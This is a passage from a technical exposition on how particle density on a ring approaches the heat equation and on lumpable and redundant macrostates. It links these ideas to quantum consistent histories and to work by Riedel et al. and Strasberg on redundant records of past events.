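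∂ρ/∂τ = ∂²ρ/∂u².

Doubling the size of the ring therefore quadruples the time that particles need to spread around it.

So far this describes only the average over many runs. To show that a single run follows the equation, we need to bound the fluctuations. Thomas Liggett proved that if the process starts from a fixed arrangement, the occupations of different sites are never positively correlated. The number of particles in a stretch of m sites therefore has a variance of at most m/4, and their density has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√m), which is 0.005 for 10,000 sites. As N grows, the density over any fixed fraction of the ring converges in probability to the solution of the heat equation.

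This doesn't make the density profile exactly lumpable. Suppose we cut the ring into blocks of 50 sites and record the number of particles in each. Whether a particle can cross a block boundary at the next swap depends on the two sites beside that boundary, so arrangements with the same block counts can have different probabilities of a crossing. These differences are negligible in the hydrodynamic limit because one particle barely changes the density of a large region, but they still contribute to the lumpability error.

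The total number of particles is exactly lumpable from the start, but it takes time to become redundant over space. Take a ring of 1,000 sites and independently assign each half a density of 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, then fill its sites at random with that density. The overall density is then close to 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The macrostate records which of these three values is closest. The table gives its errors, in bits, with the two halves as the parts:

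| Time | Redundancy error | Mediation error | Lumpability error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After 200,000 units | below 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0 |

At the start, we can infer only a half's own density from observing it. If we also know that the overall density is about 0.5, we can infer whether the other half is sparse or dense, so mediation fails. The difference in density shrinks by a factor of e about every 25,000 units of time. After 200,000 units it has almost vanished, so we can infer the overall density from either half, and the halves are nearly independent given that density. The macrostate is conserved throughout, but it becomes a good natural latent over the halves only after the particles have spread.

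### Redundant records in quantum theory

Quantum theory has a related result about events that leave records in many places. *The Objective past of a quantum universe* (Riedel, Zurek and Zwolak, 2013) studies histories, which are sequences of events such as a particle's spin pointing up at one time and down at another. Quantum theory assigns a number to each history, but these numbers aren't always probabilities, because interference can make the number for "one history or the other" differ from the sum of their separate numbers. A set of histories is consistent if its interference terms vanish, so that the numbers add like probabilities.

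Part of the world contains a record of a history if a measurement of that part alone would identify the history. Riedel and colleagues prove that a record in part B implies partial-trace consistency with respect to B. This means that the interference terms vanish when one averages over the details of B alone, and it implies ordinary consistency:

record in B → partial-trace consistency for B → consistency.

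The first arrow also holds in reverse if the whole world is in a pure state, the most complete description that quantum theory allows, but the second doesn't. Consistency alone then guarantees that a record exists somewhere, but reading it might require measuring the whole world at once.

If the world is in a mixed state, which includes uncertainty about which pure state it is in, even the first arrow can't be reversed. Suppose a quantum bit in a superposition of 0 and 1 flips a second bit whenever its value is 1. The second bit starts out random but equal to a third bit. After the interaction, the first bit's values no longer interfere, but neither of the other bits alone reveals its value. That information is stored only in their parity, which is whether they match.

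The physical environment also affects whether local records form. Riedel and colleagues note that sunlight can leave local records of an object's position, while uniform thermal light in an oven destroys interference without leaving any. Air molecules also pick up information about objects, but they scramble it by colliding with one another. Photons barely interact with one another, which is why observers get most of their information from light.

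Riedel and colleagues promised a companion paper on the connection with quantum Darwinism, a theory of how an environment acquires many copies of information about a system's present state. They never published it. Strasberg (2026), in *Redundant Records of the Past*, connects the two theories by asking whether many small fragments of the environment now record a past event X. If R is what an observer reads from a fragment, the missing information is

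H(X) − I(X; R) = H(X | R),

which is the redundancy error of X for that fragment.

Neither theory implies the other, but Strasberg proves that redundant records of past events make the probabilities approximately add up. The bound depends on how much the records of different events overlap. For two possible events x and x', this overlap is

B(x, x') = Σ √(p(r | x) p(r | x')),

where the sum runs over the possible readings r. If a spin in the environment records one of two events with a 1% chance of error, the overlap is 0.2. For ten spins with independent errors, it falls to about 0.0000001.

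In one of Strasberg's examples, the spins' errors are perfectly correlated, so a thousand spins are no more informative than one. With an error rate of 1%, the overlap stays at 0.2 however many spins we read, and the probabilities fail to add up by about 0.1. If the errors are instead independent given the event, the event also mediates between the fragments. It is then an approximate natural latent over groups of spins large enough to identify it.

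However, a redundant record of an event doesn't imply that the event can be inferred from the system's present state. Strasberg simulates a microwave cavity that starts in a superposition of zero and two photons while a stream of atoms passes through it. The cavity eventually loses its photons, but groups of eight atoms still record which number it started with. Energy conservation also limits how such records can form, because it prevents an environment from making many copies of a photon's energy. In a gas, energy is divided among the chunks, and each chunk reveals the temperature because it receives a nearly proportional share.

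These theorems don't carry over to lumpability. In a classical Markov chain, the probabilities of mutually exclusive histories always add up, so every macrostate satisfies consistency, whether or not it is lumpable. The classical version of "redundant records imply consistency" is therefore trivially true.

Consistency doesn't require histories to be Markov in quantum theory either. Suppose that at every step an environment makes many copies of the bit B from the two-region example. These records make B's histories consistent, but B is still not Markov.
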